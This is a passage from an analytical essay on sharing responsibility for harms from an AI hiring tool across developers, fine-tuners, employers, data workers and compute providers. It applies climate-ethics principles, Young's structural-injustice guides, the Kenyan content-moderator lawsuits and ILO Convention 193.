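If a harm is lawful, or nobody can trace it, everyone involved still shares a duty to change the practices behind it. But the people and firms around the hiring tool are too unequal for the same duty to suit them all. The developer could raise thousands of data workers' pay by changing one budget, while a data worker who complains may lose her next contract. Most writers on the subject think stronger actors owe more. They disagree about what counts as strength, and few try to work out how much more those actors owe.

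### Five principles from climate ethics

In climate ethics, philosophers have long argued about who should cut emissions and who should pay for adapting to a warmer world. *The future of AI in our hands?* (Persson and Hedlund, 2021) applies five influential principles from that debate to the moral duty to guide AI in a good direction. It does not address the law or blame for past accidents.

| Principle | Who should do more | In the hiring example |
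|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Whoever can achieve the most | The developer for data workers' pay, the employer for unfair rejections |
| Equality | Nobody, or whoever can make the risks and benefits of AI more equal | Everyone alike, or mainly the firms |
| Desert | Whoever creates the risks or the potential benefits | Mainly the developer and the fine-tuner |
| Need | The most vulnerable, or everyone except them, or whoever can best protect them | Data workers and applicants, or the five firms |
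| Ability | Whoever has the most knowledge, money, control and influence | Mainly the developer |

Companies, governments and institutions should bear more of the duty than most individuals, whether it is assigned by effectiveness, desert or ability. Desert usually concerns past guilt, so Persson and Hedlund make it forward-looking by basing it on who creates risk. On their version, the fine-tuner had a duty to test its tool before the tool rejected anyone.

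Whether need should reduce responsibility is more disputed. Climate ethicists usually ask less of poor countries, but Persson and Hedlund hesitate to ask less of the people most vulnerable to AI, because they think responsibility must come with influence. They would call it immoral and irrational for an organisation's annual meeting to make the board responsible for the finances but forbid it to make financial decisions. By the same reasoning, a government that asks rejected job applicants to help reform hiring tools must give them some say over those tools. Exempting the applicants from this task would give the government an excuse to ignore them.

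The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. A duty is pointless if people lack the influence to carry it out, but a regulator could give applicants influence without imposing a duty, for example by granting them a right to be heard that they are free not to use.

Persson and Hedlund conclude that nobody can dismiss ability, whichever principle they prefer, because a person cannot have a duty to do what she cannot do. But ability can change, so if small employers ought to check the tools they buy and do not know how, others should help them learn. For instance, the fine-tuner could give them pairs of test job applications that are identical except that one has a career gap.

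This finding is sound, but it sets only an upper limit on duties. A developer that could spend $100 million on better data work does not owe $100 million for that reason alone. Persson and Hedlund go slightly further. They think that when everyone agrees somebody should do a task, being able to help gives a person some duty to help, but they would weigh this duty against the burden on her.

The AI experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. They judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. The survey, run in late 2025, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. Over three rounds, they gave ratings, read each other's anonymous reasons and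 could revise their answers.

The survey's definition of responsibility combined capability, obligation and causal influence, so a high rating for developers could mean that they can prevent harm, that they ought to prevent it, or that harm will follow if they do nothing.

### Why causal share is a poor guide

Another approach is to scale each actor's duty by how much it contributed to the harm. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a measure that could be used for this. If *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before an actor's choice decided the outcome, that actor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). An actor that did not cause the outcome scores 0.

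If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning voters scores 1, because any of them could have reversed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes before one voter's choice mattered, so each scores 1/6.

Now suppose three contractors supply biased labels to the developer, and any one contractor's labels would be enough to bias the model. One contractor's choice would decide the outcome only if the other two had supplied good labels, so *k* is 2 and each contractor scores 1/3. With thirty such contractors, each scores 1/30.

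The developer that hired the contractors has the same power however many there are. It can check the labels, refuse them or pay for better ones. If checking would have prevented the bias, the developer scores 1 whether it has three contractors or thirty. But a contractor's score falls each time the developer hires another careless one, even though the contractor's own work is no better. If duties followed these scores, thirty contractors would each have very little reason to improve.

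The scores also cannot be treated as shares, because they do not always add up to 1. The three contractors' scores happen to, but the eleven voters' scores add up to almost 2. If the unfair rejections arise only from the combination of the general model, the old hiring decisions and the employer's cut-off, changing any one of these would have prevented them. The developer, the fine-tuner and the employer then score 1 each, and a regulator could not use these scores to divide the work among them.

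Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting unequal contributions. If a large contractor supplied 900,000 labels and a small one 100,000, and either batch would have been enough to cause the harm, the large one would score 0.9 and the small one 0.1 instead of 1/2 each. But weights make no difference when every contribution was necessary. In their own example, a porch that can bear 999 pounds collapses under 900 pounds of one person's garbage and 100 pounds of another's. They give each person 1/2, but both loads were necessary for the collapse, so under their definition both people score 1, with or without weights.

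Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility an actor should have expected given what it believed. If a contractor thought it was equally likely to be the only source of biased labels (a responsibility of 1) or one of three (1/3), its blame would be the average, 2/3. If it never suspected bias, its blame would be 0. Like McKeown's test of foreseeability, this measure rewards ignorance unless it is based on what the contractor should have known, an option Chockler and Halpern also allow.

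*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers what is normal, because this affects people's judgments about causes. In the hiring tool case, this refinement might lower the scores of firms that followed standard practice. Young would object because she wants to judge the standard practice itself.

None of this is a fault in the measure. Chockler and Halpern do not present it as an account of moral responsibility, and they remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. It is useful for finding out how many other causes would have produced the same harm, but it is a poor guide to who should act next, because an actor's power to prevent future harm does not shrink when others also contribute to it.

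### Young's guides applied to the hiring tool

Young's four guides (power, privilege, interest and collective ability) avoid this problem because they depend on an actor's position. The table below scores each actor from 0 (little or none) to 3 (a great deal). The first number in each cell is for the data workers' pay and conditions, and the second is for the unfair rejections.

| Actor | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
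|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data workers | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Annotation contractor | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Compute provider | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Developer | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 |
| Fine-tuner | 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Employer | 0 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| Rejected applicants | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 1 |

These are rough judgments, and a reasonable person could move many of them up or down by one. On pay, the developer ranks first on every guide except interest. It sets the budget, benefits most from cheap labels, and could join a handful of other large buyers in agreeing to better terms. The contractor can raise piece rates and offer support to workers who read disturbing text, but only within the developer's budget. It scores 1 for interest because a legal minimum that also bound its rivals would let it pay more without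 losing the contract.

The fine-tuner and the employer have most of the power over the rejections. The fine-tuner can stop training its tool on old hiring decisions, and the employer can relax its cut-off immediately. The employer also has a small interest in change because it loses good candidates.

The data workers and the applicants score highest on interest and at or near the bottom on power. Their part is to supply what they know, such as how much unpaid time data workers spend waiting for tasks, and to keep up the pressure after newspapers stop covering the harm. Young did not mean that these groups should do most of the work.

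Where to start also depends on how widely one defines the harm. The employer has the most power over its own rejections but almost none over other employers'. The fine-tuner can change the tool for all its customers, and the developer can influence every hiring tool that uses its model. One would therefore start with the employer to help its own applicants, but further upstream to help people with career gaps across the whole labour market.

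A high score for power can also hide an actor's need for someone else's help to use that power. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that the deployers who customise a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer.

Young gave no formula for combining the guides, so anyone who wants a single ranking has to choose how much weight to give each one. The next table adds up each actor's scores under four sets of weights and shows who ranks first under each.

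| What counts most | Highest total for pay and conditions | Highest total for unfair rejections |
|---|---|---|
| All four guides equally | Developer (9) | Employer (8) |
| Power, three times as much | Developer (15) | Employer (14) |
| Privilege, three times as much | Developer (15) | Fine-tuner (13) |
| Interest, three times as much | Data workers (10) | Employer and applicants (10 each) |

Any such total relies on assumptions that are hard to defend. It treats a step from 1 to 2 in power as comparable to a step from 1 to 2 in privilege. It also lets one guide make up for another, so an actor with no power can still get a high total, as the data workers do when interest counts triple. Multiplying each total by the actor's power would prevent this, but it would leave the data workers with no duty, and Young thought they had one. Theorists even disagree about whether interest should raise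 or lower a duty, since climate ethicists usually ask less of those in need.

Adding the scores is also a mistake because the guides measure different things. A data worker's evidence about her working day can't replace a larger budget, but the money will be badly spent if nobody has asked the workers what is wrong.

Some conclusions hold under any weighting of the guides without negative weights. On pay, the developer scores at least as high as the fine-tuner, the employer and the compute provider on every guide, so it never owes less than any of them. On the rejections, the employer scores at least as high as the developer on every guide, so it never owes less than the developer. These comparisons are more reliable than any total and are probably the most the guides can support.

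### From amounts to tasks

Employees need more than a ranking of firms to know what they should do at work. In *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, Zheng (2018) objects that Young's guides are "silent on just how much" time, effort and money people should give. She proposes starting from social roles instead.

A role, such as teacher or employer, is a set of expectations that apply to someone because of her relationships with other people, who enforce them with rewards and penalties. The expectations never cover every detail, so each person has to form her own idea of how to fill the role well, which Zheng calls a role-ideal. Zheng argues that people are responsible for structural injustice through their roles and should push the boundaries of those roles to make the structure more just.

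Young refused to base the duty on roles because roles help to preserve unjust systems. Zheng replies that roles are useful for change for that same reason. A system tends to undo a reform in one of its parts, so people need to press for change in many parts at once. A sympathetic dean, for example, has more room to act if the faculty have signed an open letter and students are protesting. Similarly, an engineer who wants more time to test a hiring tool is more likely to get it if a customer has asked to see the results.

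Zheng's model can also be used to answer the engineers who told Widder and Nafus that ethical questions were not theirs to answer. Under Zheng's model, their job already requires them to be good engineers, which includes thinking about what their work does to people, and the specific tasks this involves depend on their role.

A fine-tuner's job is to turn a general model into a product that works. Doing it well includes testing the tool on pairs of job applications that differ only in a career gap, before the first sale and after every update. The fine-tuner can push the boundaries of the role by limiting how strict a customer's cut-off may be, or by asking the developer how much its data workers earn.

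A procurement officer decides what goes into a contract. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists terms that cities could demand when they buy AI for public spaces. They include bans on certain uses, an impact assessment that the project must pass before it continues, paid participation by residents, and regular reviews with agreed grounds for shutting the system down. Someone buying a hiring tool could adapt nearly all of these terms.

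The officer may have few options, though. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) found that cities had to sign contracts before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. One city struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. But a specialist described negotiating over whether a vendor would cover the costs if someone sued the city for bias. An officer who cannot test a tool before signing could likewise ask for the right to cancel if it fails a test later.

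**An engineer** usually has the least authority of the three. She can keep the logs that an investigator would need, check how the tool handles blank dates, and report a failure in writing. She doesn't control what data workers earn, but she can ask who in the company checks it.

Zheng's model is better at identifying what people should do than at determining how much they should do. It gives them another reason to consider in each decision but does not settle how much weight that reason should have against a price or a deadline. People also disagree about what a role requires. A city treasurer, for example, may think that a good procurement officer gets the lowest price. Zheng accepts that her theory cannot resolve such disputes and regards arguing about them as part of the political work.

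In a company, however, the two sides of that argument are unequal, because managers write the job descriptions and decide on promotions. Persson and Hedlund's point about increasing ability is useful here. A firm with a large duty should give its engineers and buyers enough time and authority to do their part of it.

### Objections to scaling

A developer with thousands of customers could never check what they all do, and an engineer who investigated every harm in her supply chain would have no time to write code. Young answered the worry that such duties demand too much by arguing that nobody has to correct a structural injustice alone and that people may set priorities. Zheng adds that people can meet much of the duty through work they already do, though she admits that this takes time and effort, as doing any job well does.

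That is a fair reply for employees, but it is less convincing for small firms, which must pay extra for a proper audit. A $50,000 audit costs a fine-tuner with $1 million in annual revenue 5% of that revenue, but costs a developer with $1 billion only 0.005%. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a British government assessment that describes the same problem. In it, the government expects providers of AI services to make sure that they comply with the law, but acknowledges that small and medium-sized firms have fewer resources to find out whether the models they use comply. Scaling duties by ability lets a regulator ask the developer to pay for checks that its smaller customers cannot afford.

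Some people also think it unfair to "punish" the able with extra duties. Persson and Hedlund answer that responsibility is not purely a burden, because it brings influence. That will not persuade a large developer, which already has plenty of influence. A better reply is that the developer owes part of its ability to the same supply chain, including the cheap data labels.

Firms might also give up power to escape the duty that comes with it. A developer could leave all its data work to contractors, or publish its model so that it can no longer cut off a customer who misuses it. But a firm can often pass on a duty and keep the power. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management to their end-users, which can work badly if the users lack practical control. A regulator should therefore look at what a firm can still do. If the developer's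 budget still determines the piece rate for data work, the developer has kept its power over pay, whatever the terms of its contracts.

Under the principle of desert, a firm that really gives up power is still responsible for risks it created while it had control. A developer that publishes its model, for example, had a duty to test it first. Some transfers of power are welcome, such as giving an independent auditor the right to block a release. A sensible rule would let a firm hand over a duty only to someone who can carry it out and has agreed to.

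Persson and Hedlund themselves warn that giving duties to the powerful could entrench them. If responsibility must come with influence, giving the developer a larger duty seems to mean giving it more influence. It might end up acting much like a private regulator, deciding which employers may use its model and what counts as a fair rejection.

But their principle requires only as much influence as the duty needs. A data worker needs a new say in her industry's standards if she is to help set them, whereas a developer needs no new authority to increase its budget. Many duties reduce a firm's freedom, such as having to pay a minimum rate and admit an auditor. The danger is greater when a duty involves judging other people's conduct, as in deciding which customers are acceptable. For those decisions, the developer could supply money and information while a public body, perhaps with lay members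 as Browne proposes, makes the rules.

The hardest objection to answer is that people leave vague duties to others. Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004) records a talk in which Young set out her four guides. An IBM employee in the audience said she knew of no part of the company with a mandate to address injustices in production, and suspected that the staff who managed the brand's image dealt with them. Young replied that the pressure to act usually came from outside, and that some companies had appointed people to follow that pressure and monitor contractors.

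Public policy can be just as vague. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* found that the policy documents it studied spread duties along a chain of actors without consistently explaining what happens if the duties conflict or nobody performs them. None of the enforcement mechanisms in those documents applied to deployers.

Scaling alone cannot meet this objection, because somebody still has to turn a high score into a task with a deadline and settle in advance who must act if the task is not done. In the hiring example, the contract between the fine-tuner and the employer could require the fine-tuner to test how its tool treats career gaps every six months and send the employer the results. If the results did not arrive, the employer would have to stop using the tool and read the applications itself. The employer would then have a good reason to chase the results,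 and the fine-tuner would risk losing a customer if it failed to send them. The two firms could agree to this now, without waiting for the other three.

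## What is owed to data workers, and what they owe

The fine-tuner and the employer can agree on who tests the hiring tool because they deal with each other directly. A data worker usually doesn't deal directly with the developer, which can truthfully say it never employed her.

### Layers of contracts

Some data workers do small tasks from home through a platform and are paid per task. Others work shifts in an office under a supervisor. Some of the best-documented offices are in Nairobi, where Sama, a San Francisco company, hired people to label data and moderate posts for foreign clients. For a time, Sama did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes moderators in the city who had worked on material for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT.

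The lawsuits over Facebook's moderators also matter to AI developers. Removing posts from a social network and preparing a chatbot's training data are different jobs, but both involve sorting disturbing material into categories, and Sama sold both services.

In January 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, or 11–16% of that price. Sama replied that the price also had to cover its buildings, benefits and managers. Whether or not that was reasonable, a developer that wants extra money to reach the workers would have to write a minimum wage into the contract and check the payroll.

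### Pay, insecurity and psychological harm

Former Facebook moderators in Nairobi told the AP, in a report Newsday carried, that they watched horrific content for eight hours a day and earned 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($414) a month, or about $2.35 an hour over 22 working days. The Standard's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that 185 of them say they earned less than colleagues in Europe and the United States and lacked proper medical cover, including dedicated psychiatrists. Wages differ between countries for many lawful reasons, so the pay gap proves little by itself. The complaint about psychiatrists is harder to answer, because a video of a killing is as disturbing to a moderator in Nairobi as to one in Europe or the United States.

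Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* reports that the 185 moderators described these conditions in court filings. These plaintiffs are not a random sample, and many are also suing over their dismissal, so the filings cannot show how common such illness is among data workers. However, Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* reports that the Nairobi centre cut just over 200 jobs, which suggests that most of the people affected joined the suit. The filings are therefore hard to dismiss as the complaints of a few. A better study would examine a random sample of workers from several contractors, including some who label only harmless material.

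Job insecurity is easier to document. In January 2023, Meta decided to close the moderation centre that Sama ran for it, and many of the moderators, who came from several African countries, lost their work permits as well as their jobs. Three years later, Meta's exit from a contract with Sama led to larger layoffs. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried and failed to keep the work. A single client's decision can therefore end more than a thousand jobs, however well the contractor treats its staff.

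### The lawsuits in Kenya

| Who sued | Whom they sued | Main claims |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa (May 2022) | Meta and Sama | Human trafficking, poor conditions and union busting |
| Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group (December 2022) | Meta | Facebook spread hatred during the war in Tigray |
| About 185 moderators (March 2023) | Meta, Sama and Majorel, the contractor that replaced Sama | Unfair dismissal, blacklisting and psychological harm |
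| Another 30 former moderators | Meta and Sama | Trauma and exploitation |

Meta argued in the first three cases that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. It is incorporated in the United States and Ireland, and it said it had not employed the moderators. In February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case. Nothias writes that Gakeri was persuaded in part by the argument that Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there.

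Justice Byram Ongaya went further in the larger moderators' case that June. The Kenyan newspaper Nation reported that he called Meta the moderators' primary employer. He based this partly on their use of Facebook's own software to review posts. He suspended the redundancies and ordered Meta to provide psychiatric care. *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), by Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the moderators, describes the decision as probably the first of its kind in the world. The order was interim, so it did not settle who employed the moderators.

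The order also had less effect than its terms suggested. The two sides tried mediation, which collapsed in October 2023. The German broadcaster DW reported that the moderators had rejected an offer as too low, while their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said the companies had only been stalling. In December another judge found that Meta was not in contempt of court for failing to pay the moderators.

In September 2024, the Court of Appeal confirmed that both groups of claims could go to trial in Kenya. Meta said it would appeal to the Supreme Court. Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* reports that a judge refused to halt the moderators' case in the meantime. The labour court then postponed a ruling that the claimants had expected on 12 February 2026.

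In the latest important ruling, on 22 April, the court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to face cross-examination on her sworn statement, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators dispute her claims that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The court also summoned people who had given statements for Sama, and refused Sama's request to throw out Motaung's amended claim. The parties were then waiting for a hearing date.

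No court has yet decided whether Meta owes the moderators anything. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, was still calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Motaung waited 28 months for the appeal court to confirm that he could sue Meta in Kenya, and he has now waited more than four and a half years for a judgment on his claims. A worker without free lawyers and the support of a foreign charity would probably have given up.

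The Ethiopian case concerns people harmed by posts rather than by the work of removing them, but it also depends on the Nairobi centre. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the High Court accepted the case because the centre was operating when the claimants filed it. It did not matter that Sama stopped the work three months later. A client that buys data work in a country can therefore become answerable there for other harms, even after it leaves.

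That is good for claimants, but it gives clients a reason to choose countries where nobody is likely to sue, and it gives governments a reason to protect clients. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. Young described the same pressure on governments that competed for clothing factories.

### A treaty on platform work

An international minimum standard would make it harder for companies to play one country off against another. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions vote, adopted its first treaty on platform work, Convention 193. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) notes that the convention covers online work such as data labelling and content moderation, as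 well as driving and deliveries.

The strongest provisions for data workers in ILO Convention No. 193 concern health. Governments must act to prevent work-related illness among all platform workers, including the self-employed, and must protect workers who withdraw from serious and imminent danger. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads this as covering an online worker exposed to harmful content. A worker can also ask for a written explanation if an automated decision cuts off her access to tasks. De Stefano advised the workers' side during the negotiations, and governments may interpret the text more narrowly.

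The treaty does much less about pay. Platforms must pay employees at least the minimum wage, but governments only have to consider extending this to the self-employed. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* counts this as a loss for workers, because platforms can still pay freelancers piece rates below the minimum wage. Data workers who label images at home are often self-employed, at least on paper. The treaty does require governments to classify workers mainly by the facts of the job rather than the wording of the contract, so some of these freelancers may count as employees.

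It is also unclear how much the treaty would help workers in an office like Sama's. The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) defines a platform as a business that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work that a client requests. An online marketplace for small tasks clearly qualifies, but a contractor whose human supervisors hand out the work might not, though it might if software assigns and times each task.

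The treaty places its main duties on platforms and on intermediaries, the firms that supply workers to them. A developer that only buys the labels would be the client, so those duties would fall on others. If the developer ran the platform itself and found its workers through a contractor, the developer would be the platform and the contractor the intermediary. The government would have to specify which of them was responsible for what. That would be an improvement on the Kenyan cases, where the parties have spent years arguing about who is responsible.

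The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it will enter into force after two have done so, according to the labour law blog OnLabor. The United States and New Zealand were the only governments to vote against it. If Kenya ratified it, American companies could still have to follow it there, because it applies to platforms and workers operating in a member's territory. Negotiators had also planned a more detailed recommendation on how to apply the treaty, but they did not finish it, according to Human Rights Watch, as cited by RIPESS (2026), a network of cooperatives and similar organisations.

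### Whether victims can have duties

Under Young's model, data workers share the duty to change their industry because they take part in it. The philosopher Carol Gould objects that this blames the victims. It does seem perverse to tell a moderator with post-traumatic stress that she is responsible for reforming the business that made her ill.

Young replies that reforms need the workers' knowledge of the harm and that the duty carries no blame. The Kenyan cases support her point about knowledge. The moderators could tell the court whose software they used and who gave them instructions, which an outsider would have struggled to discover. They can also draw on their own experience to challenge Meta's account of who hired and dismissed them.

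Her point about blame is less convincing, because she still allows others to criticise workers who neglect the duty. Gunnemyr would excuse those for whom speaking out is too dangerous.

Data workers in Nairobi have reason to fear speaking out. Motaung says Sama dismissed him in 2019 for trying to form a union. The 185 moderators allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama. The Standard reported that some of Sama's staff asked the court to lift their non-disclosure agreements so they could give evidence in Motaung's case. One of the 30 more recent claimants appears only under a code name and accuses the companies of intimidation. Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices, and no court has ruled on these allegations. But a worker has to decide whether to speak before anyone knows whether the allegations are true. If her right to stay in Kenya depends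 on her job, even a small risk of dismissal may keep her silent.

Some workers organised anyway. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators working for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed what the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first content moderators' union, with support from Kenya's established Communications Workers' Union. This shows that workers could organise, but not that they could do so safely. Some of the founders may have had little left to lose, because Sama had announced its redundancies four months earlier.

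The law may now make organising safer. Omelo and Nyarianya, in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, report a Kenyan ruling that outsourced workers can join unions and benefit from collective agreements. A union can also speak for members who would be in danger if they gave their names. Joining one quietly is a far smaller demand than testifying, and is about as much as anyone could reasonably ask of most data workers.

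Gunnemyr's position fits these facts better than Young's, but it has an awkward consequence. The workers freest to speak are often those who have already lost their jobs, and some of them are ill. If the duty depended only on opportunity, it would fall mainly on the people the industry had hurt most. Gunnemyr can avoid this by saying their health outweighs the duty, as he does for the garment worker with a family to support.

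Clients and contractors also control much of the danger workers face in speaking up. A client could release workers from non-disclosure agreements when they report abuse, forbid its contractors from blacklisting anyone, and let union organisers into the building. Its duty to make reporting safe comes before any duty workers have to report, so until it has taken these steps, it cannot fairly complain that they didn't tell it what was wrong.

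### Whether the client may end the contract

Suppose a newspaper reports that the annotation contractor in the hiring example gives its workers no psychological support and fires those who complain. The developer's easiest response is to end the contract and announce that it takes the matter seriously.

| Basis of responsibility | What the developer owes | May it simply leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Joint action with workers and other buyers to improve the whole industry | It may change contractors, but the duty continues while it buys data work anywhere |
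| Power | Use of its control over prices and terms to end the abuse | Not if staying could end the abuse, and it is still to blame for what it could have prevented |
| Liability | Compensation for injuries for which a court holds it liable | Usually, if it respects its contract, but it still owes damages for past injuries |
| Due diligence | An attempt to end the abuse, and a share of the remedy if it contributed | Only as a last resort, after weighing the harm to the workers |

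Liability is the most permissive of the four, but the Kenyan cases could change that. If a final ruling holds that the client is the real employer, ending the contract becomes a dismissal, and the client must follow the same redundancy rules as any local firm. In April 2026, Sama, not Meta, issued redundancy notices under Kenyan employment law, even though Meta's departure had made them necessary.

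Such a ruling could also discourage clients from protecting workers. A client that checks wages, demands counsellors and limits working hours looks more like an employer than one that only orders labels. Due diligence requires this involvement, but a cautious lawyer might advise the client to do less of it. Lawmakers could remove the conflict by specifying that measures to protect a contractor's workers do not count as evidence of employment. They could also make large clients liable for unpaid wages and injuries whether or not they employ the workers, so that clients would gain nothing by avoiding oversight.

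A client is sometimes right to leave, because the contractor may refuse to change or the client may no longer need the work. Contractors also end contracts. TIME reported that Sama ended its work for OpenAI eight months early, in February 2022, and that some of the workers lost their jobs while others moved to lower-paid projects. Whichever side ends the contract, the client can reduce the harm. If the 1,108 workers whose jobs Sama cut in 2026 earned what the moderators had reported, three months' pay for all of them would have cost about $1.4 million. Psychological care would cost more, and some workers would need it for years.

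A client that only wants a better contractor can change the contractor and keep the workers. Meta still needed moderators in 2023 when it moved the work from Sama to Majorel. It could have required Majorel to offer the jobs first to the people already doing them, with better support. The moderators allege that Meta instead told Majorel not to hire them.

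## Whether compute providers answer for what their customers build

A compute provider has to decide whether to keep a customer, whereas Meta had to decide whether to keep a supplier. The provider usually has a lot of power over the customer but knows far less about what the customer does, so the four views disagree sharply about its responsibility. Someone who bases responsibility on power would expect a great deal from a company that can switch off its customers' computers. Under the liability view, the company has little responsibility unless its own service was defective.

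### What a provider can know and do

To run its business, a compute provider has to know whom to bill and how many machines to reserve, but not what customers use the machines for.

| Information | Does the provider normally have it? | What it shows in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and payment details | Yes | The developer rents the chips |
| Amount, timing and location of use | Yes | Someone is probably training or running a large model |
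| Content of the customer's files | Usually not, because of privacy commitments | Nothing |
| The customer's own customers | Usually not | Nothing about the fine-tuner or the employer |
| Work on the customer's own servers or a rival's cloud | No | Nothing |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, examined how compute providers could act as intermediaries in AI regulation. It considered three checks: verifying who the customer is, classifying the work (for instance, distinguishing training from ordinary use), and estimating how much computation the customer has used.

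A provider can make that estimate from its billing records. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip averages 40% of its maximum 10¹⁵ operations a second. The total is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Eight of these chips running for a day, which might be enough to fine-tune a small model on old job applications, perform about 3 × 10²⁰. Thousands of harmless projects look the same in the billing records, so a provider can use this method to find the largest training runs but not an unfair hiring tool.

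Compute providers often don't know what their customers' content is because they have promised not to look, even though they technically could. That promise is worth keeping, because a cloud company that searched every customer's files for wrongdoing would be carrying out mass surveillance.

If a provider learns of a harm, it can refuse a new customer, limit what an existing one may use, suspend some or all services, or report the customer to the authorities. These powers are often too blunt. The compute provider in the hiring example deals only with the developer, so to stop the unfair rejections it would have to cut off everyone who uses the developer's model, including people who don't use it for hiring. Asking the developer to investigate would be more sensible.

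### The comparison with an electricity company

An electricity company supplies homes, hospitals and illegal workshops, and few people hold it responsible for what its customers make. It sells a general input and would have to spy on customers to learn how they used it. A cloud company can make the same argument about its chips. If supplying a general input were enough to create responsibility, water companies and concrete makers would also be responsible for the hiring tool.

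One reply is that computing has very few suppliers. According to the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft control most of the world's infrastructure of very large data centres. Another reply is that a cloud company provides a continuing service and can stop serving a customer at any time, whereas a steelmaker cannot take back a beam it has sold. Both facts make refusal more effective, but both are also true of electricity companies, which are often the only supplier in their area and can cut customers off. The law usually limits when they may do so, because their customers have nowhere else to go. The small number of cloud companies is therefore as much a reason to require them to serve customers as to require them to refuse some.

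Contracts are a better way to distinguish compute providers from electricity companies. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians and require human oversight of AI, whereas an electricity company rarely restricts how customers use its power. A provider that sets such terms can hardly dismiss a reported breach as none of its business. But the duty cannot come from the terms themselves, because a rival could then escape it by setting none. The terms do show that providers can set conditions on how customers use their services.

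The comparison between compute providers and utilities is weakest when the provider has invested in its customer. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it profits from OpenAI's growth as well as from selling it compute, and an investor can ask about a company's plans in a way that a utility cannot. This is a reason to expect more of Microsoft with OpenAI than with its other customers.

EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that cloud companies do more than provide a service that customers can use as they like, because they choose every day who gets access and on what conditions. It says they have responsibilities once credible evidence of abuse emerges. That threshold is roughly right. An electricity company that learned it was powering the torture machine in Sangiovanni's example could not excuse itself by saying that it supplies everybody. A cloud provider can fairly compare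 itself to an electricity company while it has no reason to suspect a customer, but not after someone brings it specific, credible evidence of serious harm.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military spy agency, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The calls came from Gaza and the West Bank and took up as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre, according to a later Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner, *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Berger (2025) adds in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that the unit reportedly turned to Microsoft because its own infrastructure could not hold a whole population's calls. If so, Microsoft's contribution was substantial.

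Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military once. In May, Microsoft (2025) said that interviews with dozens of employees and a review of documents had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

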